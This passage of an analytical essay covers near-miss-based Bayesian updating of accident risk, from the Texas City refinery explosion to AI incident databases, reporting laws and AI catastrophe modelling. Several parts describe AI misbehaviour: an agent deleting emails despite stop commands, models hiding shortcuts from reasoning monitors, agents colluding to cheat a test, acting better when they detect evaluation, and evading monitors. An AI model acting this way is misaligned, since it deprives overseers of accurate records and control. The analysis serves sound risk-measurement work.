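The events do not fit the tree well either. Only one of the eight involved the splitter, and it happened because someone left a vent valve open for over 20 hours. The others included problems at other towers, leaking relief valves and a stack fire during a storm. The appendix table that should list each barrier's successes and failures contains only zeros, so readers cannot trace how these events changed the estimate.

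The list omitted much more relevant near-misses. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the level transmitter in over three-quarters of the splitter's start-ups. In nearly half, it stayed there for more than an hour. Operators did not report these events, and managers did not look for them in the computer records.

Even with hindsight, the estimate was too low. Eight events in 11 years is about 0.7 a year, which gives roughly a 50% chance of at least one in the next year. Kalantarnia's final figure is just over 3%. To get it, Kalantarnia fits a straight line to the release probability, treats the slope, 0.0008 a year, as the rate of releases, and then adds the results for nine overlapping periods. But the slope measures only how fast the probability was growing. At a true rate of 0.0008 a year, the chance of at least one release in 12 years would be under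 1%, yet this unit had already had eight releases and fires.

### What a fair forward test needs

In a fair test, the analyst freezes the event tree, the priors and the rules for counting events, and writes down a forecast with its full range, before looking at later data. The analyst also compares the forecast with simpler ones, such as the average count so far or the unrevised design estimate. If the event tree doesn't predict the later data better than these do, its extra detail has not improved the forecast.

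We can compare forecasts by the probability each gave to what happened. Suppose an analyst had stopped the Texas City calculation at the end of 1999, after six of the eight events, and, as Kalantarnia does, had treated the tree's release probability of 0.57% as a yearly figure. Two more events followed in the next five years.

| Forecast at the end of 1999 | Expected events, 2000–2004 | Probability of exactly two |
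|---|---|---|
| Event tree | 0.03 | 0.04% |
| Average of the first six years | 5 | 8.4% |

The simple average was too high, but it gave the actual outcome over 200 times the probability that the event tree did. This is not a fair test of prediction, because the tree and the list of events date from after the explosion. A full test would repeat the comparison over many periods and multiply the probabilities each method gave to the actual outcomes. It would also check whether about 95% of the outcomes fell inside the 95% ranges.

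Meel and colleagues' cross-validation on company incident reports and Amer and Long's forecasts of hard-drive failures come closer to this standard, but both concern frequent events. Testing an accident rate directly takes a large fleet. Over 4,350 tank-years, the tank's updated estimate implies an average of three major releases, while the design estimate implies 0.4. If no release occurred in that time, the updated estimate would look doubtful, because there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none if it were correct. A fleet of 500 similar tanks would take almost nine years to accumulate 4,350 tank-years.

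The step just before the accident is quicker to test. The updated figures imply that an excursion reaches each tank's relief system once in 14 years, compared with once in 100 years in the original design. Across 100 similar tanks, that is about seven excursions a year instead of one, so a year of records could show which estimate was closer. The relief system's failure probability would still need separate tests.

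### When the plant changes

The basic update responds slowly when a plant changes, because it gives old data full weight. To discount them, the analyst multiplies both parameters of the gamma distribution by a number δ between 0 and 1 each year before adding the new data:

new a = δ × old a + events this year

new b = δ × old b + 1

With δ at 0.8, the record has an effective length of about 1/(1 − 0.8), or five years. Take the earlier example of a tank that has four excursions a year for ten years and then eight a year:

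| Time | Estimate without discounting | Estimate with δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| After ten years at 4 a year | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| After one year at 8 a year | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| After three years at 8 a year | 4.7 | 6.0 |

The discounted estimate responds faster, but just before the change its standard deviation is 0.93 excursions a year, compared with 0.59 without discounting. An analyst can choose δ by checking which value would have forecast earlier years best, as long as the choice is final before the test begins.

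Discounting allows for change in either direction. The *power-law process* instead assumes a steady trend. The expected number of events by time t is (t/θ)^β, where θ sets the scale, and the event rate at time t is

(β/θ) × (t/θ)^(β−1)

If β is 1, the rate is constant. If β is above 1, events become more frequent, and if it is below 1, they become rarer. For n events at times t₁ to tₙ in a record of length T, the standard estimate is

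β = n / [ln(T/t₁) + … + ln(T/tₙ)]

Halim (2019), in *Cumulative Risk Assessment to Analyze Increased Risk Due to Impaired Barriers*, applied this model to the causes of the 137 offshore fires mentioned earlier. Design flaws and inadequate job safety analysis (the review of a task's hazards before work starts) became less frequent causes, while most other factors became more frequent. A constant rate would have been too high for those two causes and too low for most of the others. Such trends can also reflect changes in what investigators look for.

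A trend fitted to few events can be badly misleading. For the eight Texas City events, counting time from January 1994 to the day of the explosion, β is about 0.45. The unit would have seemed to be improving, with a current rate of 0.32 events a year, less than half its long-run average. Three of the eight events occurred in February 1994, and counting them as one raises β to 0.67. Kalantarnia's curve for the unit, however, rose 37-fold over much the same period.

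Repairs cause a sudden change rather than a trend. If the tank's shut-off failed because a valve seized, and the owner has since replaced the valve, the failure is weak evidence about the new one. Resetting the shut-off's failure probability to its 5% prior would lower the accident estimate from 6.9 to 4.0 in 10,000 years. The old failure may still be evidence about similar valves elsewhere on the site, or about the quality of maintenance.

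The analyst should give credit for a repair only after somebody has completed and checked it. At the end of 2004, the Texas City refinery had closed only 33% of the actions from its process safety investigations, according to the CSB. An analyst who assumed that the refinery had fixed the cause of every incident would have lowered the estimate for work that nobody had done.

### Accidents outside the tree

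Updating changes only the probabilities of paths already on the tree, so if overfilling is missing, near-misses on other paths won't add it. The refinery had good reasons to include it. In February 1994, operators overfilled another tower in the same unit after a faulty level transmitter misled them. That July, a tower at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales filled for several hours while its outlet was shut, which led to a fire and explosion. CSB also cites specialist Henry Kister's review of 900 distillation tower malfunctions, which found that half of those at the base of a tower involved high liquid levels. An analyst can often find missing paths in accident reports from other plants.

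A tree can also include all the right barriers and still misrepresent how they fail. On the day of the Texas City explosion, the splitter's level transmitter gave false readings, its sight glass was too dirty to use, and a backup high-level alarm did not sound. Kalantarnia's design failure probabilities for a transmitter, a sight glass and an alarm of this kind are 1%, 10% and 15%. If they failed independently, all three would fail together 1.5 times in 10,000. But staff had already reported faults in the transmitter and the sight glass, and managers allowed the start-up anyway. A model for that morning should have counted both as failed, as the NRC's analysts do when they score an event.

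Kalantarnia's tree may also end too early. It stops at a release, with an assigned loss of $10 million. The actual loss was over $1.5 billion, because the vapour ignited and contractors were working in trailers as close as 121 feet from the drum. Six of the eight earlier events had also produced vapour clouds at or near ground level, and none exploded. Six clouds without an explosion rule out only ignition probabilities above about 39%, so they were weak evidence that the next cloud would be harmless.

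A plant can monitor how complete the tree is by keeping a list of precursors that do not fit any path. If the list grows, the tree needs more branches, and the accident estimate is probably too low. In the NRC's programme, 30% of precursors over a decade did not fit any path. A short list is less informative, because a rare cause such as the flood at Fukushima may leave no precursors of its own.

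### Whether small and large accidents share causes

In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers often draw these figures as a triangle and infer that fewer small accidents will mean fewer large ones. Near-miss updating estimates its own ratio from the record, so it doesn't depend on Heinrich's, but it works only if the frequent events share causes with the rare one.

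The towers that overfilled in 1994 and 2005 both filled for hours with no outflow while a faulty transmitter misled the operators. According to industry guidelines cited by CSB, almost all serious accidents have earlier warning signs, such as near-misses. That is useful for deciding what to investigate, but because it is based only on cases that ended in accidents, it does not show how often the same signs occur without an accident following.

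The strongest evidence against a single triangle also comes from Texas City. In July 2004, the refinery's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to BP's head of refining. Yet from 2002 to 2004, leaks and other losses of containment rose 52%, from 399 to 607 a year. BP executives considered intervening further at the refinery but did not, because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". According to CBS News, the Baker Panel later found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety. Elliott's study of US chemical facilities also found only a weak link between injuries and major accidents.

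The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a site has 95 falls and cuts a year and five leaks, and only leaks can cause an explosion. If the falls and cuts halve and the leaks rise by 52%, the total drops from 100 to about 55. An analyst who used the total as a precursor count would conclude that the site had become much safer, although the risk of an explosion had risen by about half.

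Small and large accidents can therefore share causes within one type of hazard even if they do not across a whole site. Regulators and companies have since started to track process safety separately. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes an American industry standard from 2010 with four tiers of process safety indicators, two suitable for national reporting and two for use within each plant. An accident estimate needs an even narrower set of precursors. The count for an overflow should include a high level in the splitter, which is an early stage of the same sequence, but not a worker's fall from a ladder.

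## Collecting AI incident and near-miss reports that could support an update

The tank's records could support an update because the analyst knew what counted as an excursion, how long the tank had run, and how often each barrier had worked and failed, and because the rules for recording events had stayed the same. AI records would have to meet the same four conditions.

Suppose a company uses a software agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. The initiating event is an attempt by the agent to delete data without permission. In 100,000 tasks, the agent makes 40 such attempts. The permission system blocks 36 of them, an automatic monitor stops three of the other four, and an engineer notices the remaining one in time.

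| Barrier | Demands | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Permission system | 40 | 4 |
| Monitor | 4 | 1 |
| Engineer | 1 | 0 |

An analyst could put these counts into the gamma and beta formulas, with tasks in place of years. But outsiders would probably hear only about the attempt that reached the engineer, if they heard about any. It would seem to them that the permission system and the monitor had each failed on their only demand, and they couldn't tell how many tasks the agent had completed safely.

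### Public databases

The AI Incident Database collects "harms or near harms" caused by AI systems in real use. Anyone can submit a report, and people review them (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Most reports are press articles, and several often describe the same incident. In October 2025, the database had 5,300 reports of 1,200 incidents (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*). By May 2026, it had 6,173 reports.

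Some entries in the database resemble the near-misses that an update needs. For example, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists one in which an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a Meta AI director despite commands to stop. This is evidence that a barrier failed, but the database does not record the times when an agent obeyed such a command, so it cannot be used to estimate a failure probability. The database is also a weak guide to trends. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between its monthly counts and the collisions that companies must report to California.

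The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a larger and more automated collection. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day. They label an event an *incident* if AI has led to harm, such as an injury or a violation of rights, and a *hazard* if it could plausibly do so. By autumn 2026, the OECD had listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards.

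Hazards are a much broader category than near-misses. The OECD monitor applied the label "hazard" to an article about the possible misuse of AI for espionage and disinformation, and to the development and funding of AI-enabled weapons. Neither case describes a sequence of events that began and then stopped before serious harm. An analyst who counted hazards as near-misses would therefore count public concern as well as events.

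The monitor also contains duplicates. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2024 and 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 85 matching entries, but four individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

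The third source, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to classify incidents in the AI Incident Database by severity, cause and type of risk. It adds no incidents of its own. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested the approach more formally, comparing eight models with two experts on ten incidents. The experts first worked separately, and their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then settled on joint answers, which several models matched at least as well as the experts had matched each other. On risk levels under the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance. With revised instructions, Claude Opus 4.6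 reached the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications. But MIT had developed those instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do worse on new ones.

An accident estimate depends on which barriers failed, so even perfect severity ratings, which measure the harm that occurred, would be of limited use. If the agent's last attempt had got past every barrier except the engineer, it would still be rated harmless. None of the tracker's five classifications covers barriers.

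### Why the counts are rising

The AI Incident Database assigned 101 new incident numbers from August to October 2025, according to Atherton's 2025 roundup, and 108 in the next three months, according to Atherton's February 2026 roundup. It assigned 109 from February to April 2026 and 148 from May to July, so the three-month count rose 47% in nine months.

Part of the rise comes from how the editors work. After seeing reports of AI-generated election videos in Kosovo, Atherton searched local coverage for earlier cases. About 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, and without them the rise would be 32%. Other entries describe events from years earlier, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

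More generally, the number of recorded incidents is a product:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

A rising count could come from any of the three. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate them for American chatbot users who seek support about suicide or self-harm. A conversation is harmful here if the chatbot encourages thoughts of either or fails to discourage them.

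| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Relevant conversations (estimated) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations (estimated) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Total harm from chatbots is estimated to have risen by about two-thirds while the risk per conversation fell by almost half, although someone looking only at the entries might think chatbots had become six times as dangerous. These estimates are rough. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability that use rose and the risk per conversation fell, and a 32% probability that the direction of change cannot be determined from the data.

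The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This corrects for the growth in coverage, but the amount of AI news doesn't measure exposure, which is how often people use AI. Articles about a company's share price, for example, add to the news even if people use its products no more than before.

### What the law requires developers to report

Mandatory reports could make the records more complete, but the main laws in Europe and the United States mostly apply after serious harm has occurred.

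| Law | Applies from | Trigger | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55: general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 | Serious incident | EU AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | In practice, probably December 2027 or August 2028 | Serious incident | Mainly national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |
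| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Critical safety incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

The EU date is uncertain because of a 2026 amendment. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk systems (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025), but the amendment postponed the sections of the Act that classify such systems and set their requirements (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until then, Article 73 will probably have little to apply to. The amendment also sends some serious-incident reports to the AI Office (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

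The Act counts an incident as serious only if it has led to harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights, so near-misses do not count. Mengesha and colleagues add that no EU body has a mandate to combine or publish the reports.

California's law covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which has four triggers:

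- theft, alteration or unauthorised access involving a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through listed causes such as a cyberattack
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

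A near-miss could enter the record only through the deception trigger, because the other triggers require that someone has been harmed. The deception trigger excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, where developers probably observe deception most often.

A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outside analysts will have to rely on an anonymised yearly summary, which the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027.

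New York's law is not yet in force. The events that must be reported are nearly the same as in California, but developers will have 72 hours to report them, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2028. These reports will also be exempt from public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. That would help states pool reports, though most would still concern actual harm.

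A rule that requires reports only after harm discards nearly all the evidence needed for an update. Such a rule would have produced no reports about the tank in two years, because none of the ten excursions hurt anyone.

### How other industries collect near-misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It finds that near-misses make up the vast majority of safety incidents. In one hospital study it cites, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Yet mandatory reporting generally covers severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary.

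American aviation has the best-known voluntary reporting system, which has received over two million reports since 1975. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs the system, which removes reporters' identities and gives them some protection from penalties. When the railways copied it, only 23 of 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation system would transfer easily to AI, because competition discourages companies from sharing information and the harms are spread across many industries. McGregor identifies product liability as another obstacle, because records of accidents and malfunctions can expose a company to it.

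Voluntary reports are good for discovering hazards but poor for estimating rates, because nobody knows what share of events people report. The nuclear precursor programme is a better model for an update because operators must report whenever a safety function fails, whether or not anyone was harmed. An AI equivalent would require a report whenever, for example, an agent got past its permission system.

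Exemptions in such a rule could leave incidents unreported. Wei and Heim cite research on American data-breach laws, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies in states with this exemption did not report thefts of encrypted data even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. An AI rule that exempted "tests" or "research use" could create a similar gap.

### Developers' own records and outside evaluators

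Developers are the most promising source, because their systems can log routine use and successful interventions as well as failures. The chatbot estimates above depended on data that OpenAI disclosed. In October 2025, it reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also published how often its models gave undesirable answers, so Mengesha and colleagues had something close to data on demands and failures.

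OpenAI measured undesirable answers in "challenging" conversations, but Mengesha and colleagues applied the results to all conversations about self-harm. If ordinary conversations are easier to handle, the estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are too high. The disclosure also covered only one company's products, and OpenAI chose what to measure and when to publish it.

Outside evaluators with access to a developer's internal records could check such figures and test how complete its record of near-misses is. An evaluator could draw a random sample of agent sessions, look for attempts to get around permissions, and see how many the developer had already recorded. That would give a direct estimate of q, the share of events that enter the record. The sample would need to include sessions that no alarm had flagged, since otherwise the evaluator and the developer could miss the same events. Redacting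 technical details from the findings would do little harm as long as the counts and the exposure remained. Restricting the evaluator to one product could do more harm, because the findings would not show how often the same failure occurred in other products.

### When the model affects its own record

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Training can change what a model writes without changing its behaviour, a weakness that alarm logs do not share.

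Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of coding tasks and discusses 90 of them in its reasoning. During further training, its developer accidentally penalises reasoning that mentions shortcuts. On the same tasks, the model still takes 100 shortcuts but discusses only 40.

An analyst who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would record a 56% fall, even though the model's behaviour had not improved. Analysts cannot tell from the written reasoning whether a model has stopped taking shortcuts or just stopped mentioning them.

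The unmentioned shortcuts also matter more for an accident estimate, because a monitor that relies on the written reasoning is unlikely to catch them. The penalty could therefore weaken a barrier while making the record look better. After any training change that might affect what a model reveals, an analyst should re-estimate q from evidence that does not depend on the model's own account, such as a log of the files the model changed.

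### The minimum fields

California's reporting form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's will have the same four fields, according to IRMI. That may be enough to alert an official, but an update needs to know which barriers worked and which failed. For the agent that tried to delete data, a usable report of the attempt that reached the engineer could look like this:

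| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Event number, shared by all reports of the event | 0040 |
| Date and setting | 3 November, real use |
| Model, version, tools and permissions | Version 2.1, with access to the company's files |
| Initiating event, under a written definition | Attempt to delete data without permission |
| Each barrier called on, in order, and its result | Permission system failed, monitor failed, engineer stopped the deletion |
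| Condition of any barriers not called on | Backup copy present and tested |
| End state | No data lost |
| How the event came to light | The engineer noticed it |

Scoring how close the event came to an accident requires knowing the condition of the remaining barriers. The engineer who caught the deletion was the last barrier unless the company had a tested backup from which it could have recovered the data.

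Individual reports cannot provide the exposure, so the company should also publish totals for each period and each version of the system, including the number of tasks and the number of initiating events that finished in each end state. It should also report any change in the recording rules. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for defining such totals: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the time period. For this agent, the question would be how many tasks with access to company files led to an unauthorised deletion attempt each month.

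An automatic log can count the 36 attempts that the permission system blocked. The monthly total is enough for the update, so nobody needs to write a separate report on each attempt.

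## Applying the update to the probability of an AI catastrophe

If a developer kept records like these for all its agents, an analyst could try to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or comparable harm, in the same way as the probability of a release from the tank. The initiating event is a harmful action by a deployed agent. An automatic check may stop it. If the check fails, a person may notice the action and reverse it. If nobody does, backups, separate networks and limits on the agent's access may still keep the damage within one organisation. If these fail too, the damage spreads and causes mass harm.

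The figures in this example are illustrative. In one year, the agents take 1,000 harmful actions. The automatic check stops 900 and people reverse the other 100, so nothing reaches containment. Two analysts agree on every prior except the one for containment. The pessimist thinks containment fails once in 100 demands, and the optimist once in a million.

| Quantity | Prior | Data | Prior mean | Posterior mean |
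|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions per year | Gamma(1, 0.002) | 1,000 in 1 year | 500 | 999 |
| Automatic check fails | Beta(1, 9) | 100 in 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Person fails | Beta(1, 19) | 0 in 100 | 5% | 0.83% |
| Containment fails (pessimist) | Beta(1, 99) | No demands | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Containment fails (optimist) | Beta(1, 999,999) | No demands | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

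The pessimist's estimate falls from one catastrophe in 40 years to one in 120 years, and the optimist's from one in 400,000 years to one in 1.2 million years. Both fall by two-thirds because the people's perfect record outweighs the doubling in harmful actions. The two estimates still differ by a factor of 10,000, as they did before the update, and another thousand reports of the same kind would not narrow that gap.

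Only demands on containment could do that, and containment would have to hold in about 111,000 of them to bring the two analysts' estimates within a factor of ten of each other. A single failure, which would itself be the catastrophe, would favour the pessimist's figure over the optimist's by 10,000 to 1.

Real estimates of AI risk also differ very widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers on existential risk, a narrower category than catastrophe. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5%. Language models' estimates were much closer together, with a mean of 10.2% and a middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8%. This agreement is weaker evidence for a prior than it looks, because the models learn from much of the same text. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in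 AI Risk Modeling*, also warn of circularity when AI systems estimate the risks of AI.

### How many harmful actions go unrecorded

The example assumes that the developer records every harmful action. If it records only a share q, the true number is 1,000/q. A q between 1% and 50% would put the true number between 2,000 and 100,000, a fiftyfold range. If q is the same for every end state, the accident estimate is uncertain by the same factor. The pessimist's estimate could then be anything from one catastrophe in 60 years to one in 14 months, and the pessimist's highest estimate is 500,000 times the optimist's lowest.

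Everybody would notice a catastrophe, so a year without one is evidence against the top of that range, but only weak evidence. Even at a rate of one catastrophe every 14 months, a year has a 43% chance of passing without any. Ten years without one would nearly rule that rate out, but the agents in use at the end of the decade would have little in common with those at the start.

An audit would help much more than another year of reports. Suppose an evaluator searched a random sample of sessions and found 200 harmful actions, of which the developer had recorded 40. Then q would be about 20%, with a 95% range of roughly 15% to 26%, and the fiftyfold uncertainty would shrink to less than twofold. Outsiders who rely on public databases cannot do this. Mengesha and colleagues treat the databases as a lower bound on harm, and note that for most kinds of AI harm, usage data either do not exist or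 are not public.

Evaluations can produce counts faster than real use, but many report only the share of runs that went wrong within a fixed number of steps. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), which examines 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations, points out that this share is not the chance of failure per attempt. Suppose one agent makes a single harmful attempt per run, with a 20% chance of getting past the check, and another makes 22 attempts per run, each with a 1% chance. Both go wrong in about 20% of runs, although the second agent faces a stronger check. With twice as many steps, the second agent might make 44 attempts and go wrong in 36% of runs. To use such results in an event tree, an analyst also needs the number of attempts.

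### Driverless cars

Driverless cars come closest to providing the data that an update needs. Companies report their driverless miles to California, so analysts know the exposure. Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure for deepfakes from the number of programmers who had starred the main open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Crashes are also easy to grade by severity, from a dented bumper to a death.

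Suppose a company's driverless cars have covered 300 million miles, with 80% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough that chance would be unlikely to explain so large a difference.

Fatal crashes are much rarer. Suppose human drivers have roughly one per 100 million miles, or three per 300 million. An 80% reduction would lower the expected number over 300 million miles to 0.6. The chance of no fatal crashes over that distance would be 55% at the lower rate and 5% at the human rate, so a record with none would favour the lower rate by about eleven to one. It would be weaker evidence of the size of the improvement, because a 50% reduction would still give a 22% chance of no fatal crashes. With an 80% reduction, it would take 1.5 billion miles to expect three fatal crashes.

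The injury crashes can help, because

fatal crash rate = injury crash rate × share of injury crashes that are fatal

If that share is the same as for human drivers, fatal crashes also fall by 80%. If driverless cars mainly avoid slow, minor collisions, the share might be three times as high, and fatal crashes would fall by only 40%. Unlike in the catastrophe example, more driving will gradually settle the question, because some crashes reach the last stage and data can still be collected afterwards.

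Software changes make the record less useful. If the current version drove only 30 million of the miles, a record without a fatal crash would rule out only rates above ten per 100 million miles, whereas the full distance would rule out rates above one per 100 million. An analyst can treat successive versions like similar plants and partly pool their data, but only if the software update did not change the behaviour in question.

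Unusual events are another difficulty. Suppose several of the cars drive into a construction closure on a freeway without injuring anyone, and the regulator then bans them from freeways. The event adds nothing to a count of injury crashes, but it is an important near-miss because several cars made a similar mistake.

Miles are also a poor measure of exposure for this kind of error. If the cars had encountered 50 such closures and mishandled one, the failure rate would be 2% of closures, however many uneventful miles they drove in between. The ban would change the mix of driving, so a later change in crashes per mile might reflect the return to city streets rather than better software.

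### Where agents differ from plant equipment

A relief valve can stay in service for decades, while developers replace AI models within months. By the time an analyst has a year of records, the model that produced them may no longer be in use. However, agents produce data much faster than tanks do. At the illustrative rate above, a model in service for four months would take about 330 harmful actions and place 33 demands on people. The permission system and the human reviewers may also stay the same when the model changes, so part of their record carries over. But a more capable model may get past a check that stopped its predecessor every time. After a large jump in capability, the old failure probability works best as the centre of a wide prior.

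Many agents may run on the same model, so a single flaw can affect them all. Agents can also influence one another. In one incident, discussed below, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately helped one another cheat on a test.

Statisticians allow for this kind of dependence by reducing the sample size. If the outcomes of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then n agents provide about as much information on the average rate as

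n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, a group of 1,200 agents counts as about ten.

AI systems used as barriers can also fail together, like the alarm and shut-off that shared a sensor. If three AI reviewers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and half of each one's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, they all miss one action in 20, instead of the one in 1,000 they would miss if their misses were independent. An analyst can give the shared blind spot its own branch in the tree and count an outbreak of cheating as one event. The estimate is then more accurate but much less certain, because it rests on fewer independent events than the raw count.

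A model may also behave better in tests than in real use. Jackson and colleagues report that experts' concerns about test data include models' awareness of being evaluated. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks. If it recognises 80% of tests, never misbehaves in those, and treats the rest as real tasks, it will misbehave in 0.2% of tests, a fifth of the true rate.

This is a good reason to prefer near-misses from real use over test results. But a model may also evade its monitors in real use, and the log will not include the actions they miss. Audits that do not depend on the monitors can find some of those actions.

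The worst paths to catastrophe may have no precursors at all. An agent that waited for a single decisive opportunity would leave no near-misses to count. An analyst can deal with this openly by adding a separate allowance for paths that are not on the tree:

total rate = rate from listed paths + allowance for unlisted paths

If the optimist allows one catastrophe in 10,000 years for unlisted paths, that is 120 times the tree's estimate of one in 1.2 million, so near-misses on the listed paths will hardly change the total. A falling estimate for the listed paths is therefore not evidence that the total has fallen much. Near-misses are still useful for deciding which safeguards to repair.

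Finally, attackers look for ways around a safeguard, unlike a chemical behind a closed valve. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ransomware group that used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, and now increasingly just steals them. Attackers can also keep trying. A check that stops 90% of attempts will let at least one of ten independent attempts through 65% of the time, so the analyst should count campaigns as well as single attempts.

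The people who guard the system adapt too. Staff who have seen the automatic check work for months may stop reading its alerts, which would make last year's estimate of their failure probability too low. But every attempt that gets through can show the developer what to fix. The analyst can track changes in both directions by discounting old data, as for a changing plant, but the estimate will always lag behind a sudden change of tactics.

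### Quantitative models of AI risk

Several groups have begun to build AI risk models from the same components as an event tree. Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M. (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, trace pathways from a system's capabilities to harm in society. They estimate the likelihood of a harmful scenario as

P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

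They place the results in bands that span orders of magnitude. This suits the weak data, but it makes the estimate insensitive to near-misses. Even the tank's nearly sevenfold increase could have stayed within one band.

The research group SaferAI has produced more detailed figures. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues apply it to nine types of cyberattack. For each type, they multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They first use threat reports, case studies and expert review to estimate the risk without AI. They then ask how much each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain test problems. Nine human experts answered for one type of attack,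 and language models playing the role of experts answered for the others.

In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time increased expected damage. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also recommend modelling extreme losses separately, because their method estimates average yearly damage and probably understates rare catastrophes.

This work uses past incidents to help set its starting figures, but it estimates the effect of AI from test scores and expert judgement, not from a running count of AI incidents. One obstacle to such a count, also found in the plant records, is under-reporting. Attackers reveal little, mostly about their successes, and victims can report only the attacks they detect, so the records omit most of the failed attacks that would show how well the barriers work. The study also leaves out the AI developer's own safeguards, because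 determined attackers can currently get around most of them. A developer's near-miss records would be most informative about those safeguards.

The methodology paper discusses how to check such models against later events. If a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and none appeared, that would be strong evidence against it. But AI systems and attacks both change quickly, so it is hard to tell how much of any rise is due to a particular level of AI. As a cleaner test, the researchers suggest recording predictions before running experiments that compare attackers with and without AI. They add that if evaluations underestimate what AI systems can do, perhaps because a system hides its abilities, the estimates from every model that relies on those evaluations will be too low.

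Other researchers propose updating more directly. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss as

P(failure) × P(harm, if there is a failure) × average severity of the harm

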